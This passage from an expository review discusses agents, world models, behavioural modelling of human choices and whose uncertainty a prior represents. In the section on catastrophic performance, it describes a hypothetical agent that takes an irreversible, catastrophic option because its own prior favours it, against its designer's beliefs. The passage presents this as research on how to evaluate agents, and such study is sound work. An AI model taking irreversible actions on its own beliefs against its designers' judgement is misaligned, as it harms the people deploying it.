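Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent that chooses between two incompatible bets by flipping a coin always achieves at least half the best success rate, so if δ were 1/2 or more, it could meet the requirement without its choices revealing anything. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet that the robot fails three times in a row than that it succeeds on a single try, but prefers the bet on success when the alternative is four failures in a row. The robot's probability of success then lies between about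 0.28 and 0.32.

The extension also covers agents that can see only part of the state, or none of it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent must know the relevant probability to choose the better bet. After that choice it can move at random and may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

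These methods need an agent that accepts a stated task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their task from experience, so any knowledge of the world must be in their memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent has low average regret on suitable prediction tasks, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for different bets. Such evidence can be coarse, because an agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.9 take the same side of an even-money bet.

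### Fitting agents to people

Psychologists face these problems whenever they explain human choices with a formal agent. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) split the explanation into three models. The task model describes the experiment, including its states, actions and rewards. The agent model specifies what the participant is assumed to believe and how the participant updates those beliefs, uses them to value each option, and decides. The data model allows for slips between the unobserved decision and the recorded action.

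Together, the three models give a probability for each action a participant took, given everything before it. The researchers choose the parameters that make the record most probable, then compare agent models by their log loss. Suppose one agent model predicts 80 of a participant's 100 two-way choices and another predicts 75. With each model's rate of slips fitted to the data, their losses are about 72 and 81 bits, against 100 for guessing. The record is therefore about 490 times as probable under the first model as under the second.

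Before trusting such a comparison, researchers simulate choices from each agent and check that the fitting procedure picks out the agent and parameters that produced them. This check would expose the flat-prior agent and the urn agent as indistinguishable. Ostwald and colleagues describe a similar equivalence in a task where people look for the more profitable of two options. The beliefs of a Bayesian learner there match those of a Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard psychological model that moves an estimate by some fraction of each prediction error. For a coin with a flat prior, the matching rule is

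estimate ← estimate + (outcome − estimate) / (n + 3)

where n is the number of earlier flips and heads counts as 1. Starting from 1/2, this gives 0.6 after heads, heads, tails, as Laplace's rule does, without any weights on biases. The more familiar version keeps the fraction fixed. With a fraction of 1/3, it gives 0.52 after the same flips, so choices can in principle distinguish it from Bayesian learning.

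Experimenters also reduce the ambiguity by explaining the structure of the task to participants, which suggests a hypothesis class, and by controlling the rewards. Both steps rely on participants believing the instructions and caring about the rewards as the model assumes.

### Whose uncertainty does the prior express?

Even when researchers write down a prior, they can disagree about whose beliefs it represents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, put a prior on an environment's dynamics, its starting state and the reward function that represents its designer's preferences. They treat this prior as the designer's uncertainty, whereas many papers would treat it as the agent's initial beliefs. The designer's uncertainty includes what they could resolve by thinking for longer. For example, a designer may be able in principle to write out all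 their preferences as a program, but not yet know what the program would contain.

Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent's prior is part of its algorithm, so an evaluation should test it too. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an irreversible one that gives either 1 or 0 per step forever. An agent that assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.6 takes the irreversible option, which is optimal by its own prior. If the designer assigns that outcome a probability of 0.01, the agent's expected reward by the designer's beliefs is 0.01 per step, and deploying it would be a disaster. Every Bayes-optimal agent is optimal by its own prior, so judging agents by their own priors cannot identify the dangerous ones. The researchers want to study when misaligned agents cause catastrophes, so they would use the beliefs of the designer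 or a third party.

Predicting or explaining what an agent will do requires the other reading. The agent took the irreversible option because its own probability was 0.6, not the designer's 0.01. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that an agent's beliefs can be consistent but wrong, for instance after it is moved to an environment where its old inferences no longer hold. Even then, its own prior governs how it learns. The regret bound of log(1/w(μ)) also depends on the weight the agent gives the true hypothesis, not the weight the designer gives it.

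A system's prior is easiest to identify when somebody wrote it into the program. Nobody wrote one into a trained network or an animal, and several priors may fit its behaviour equally well. This often doesn't matter for prediction, since anyone forecasting the urn agent's next bet on the coin could use the flat prior and get the same answer. The choice of description starts to matter when somebody intervenes by turning the coin over.
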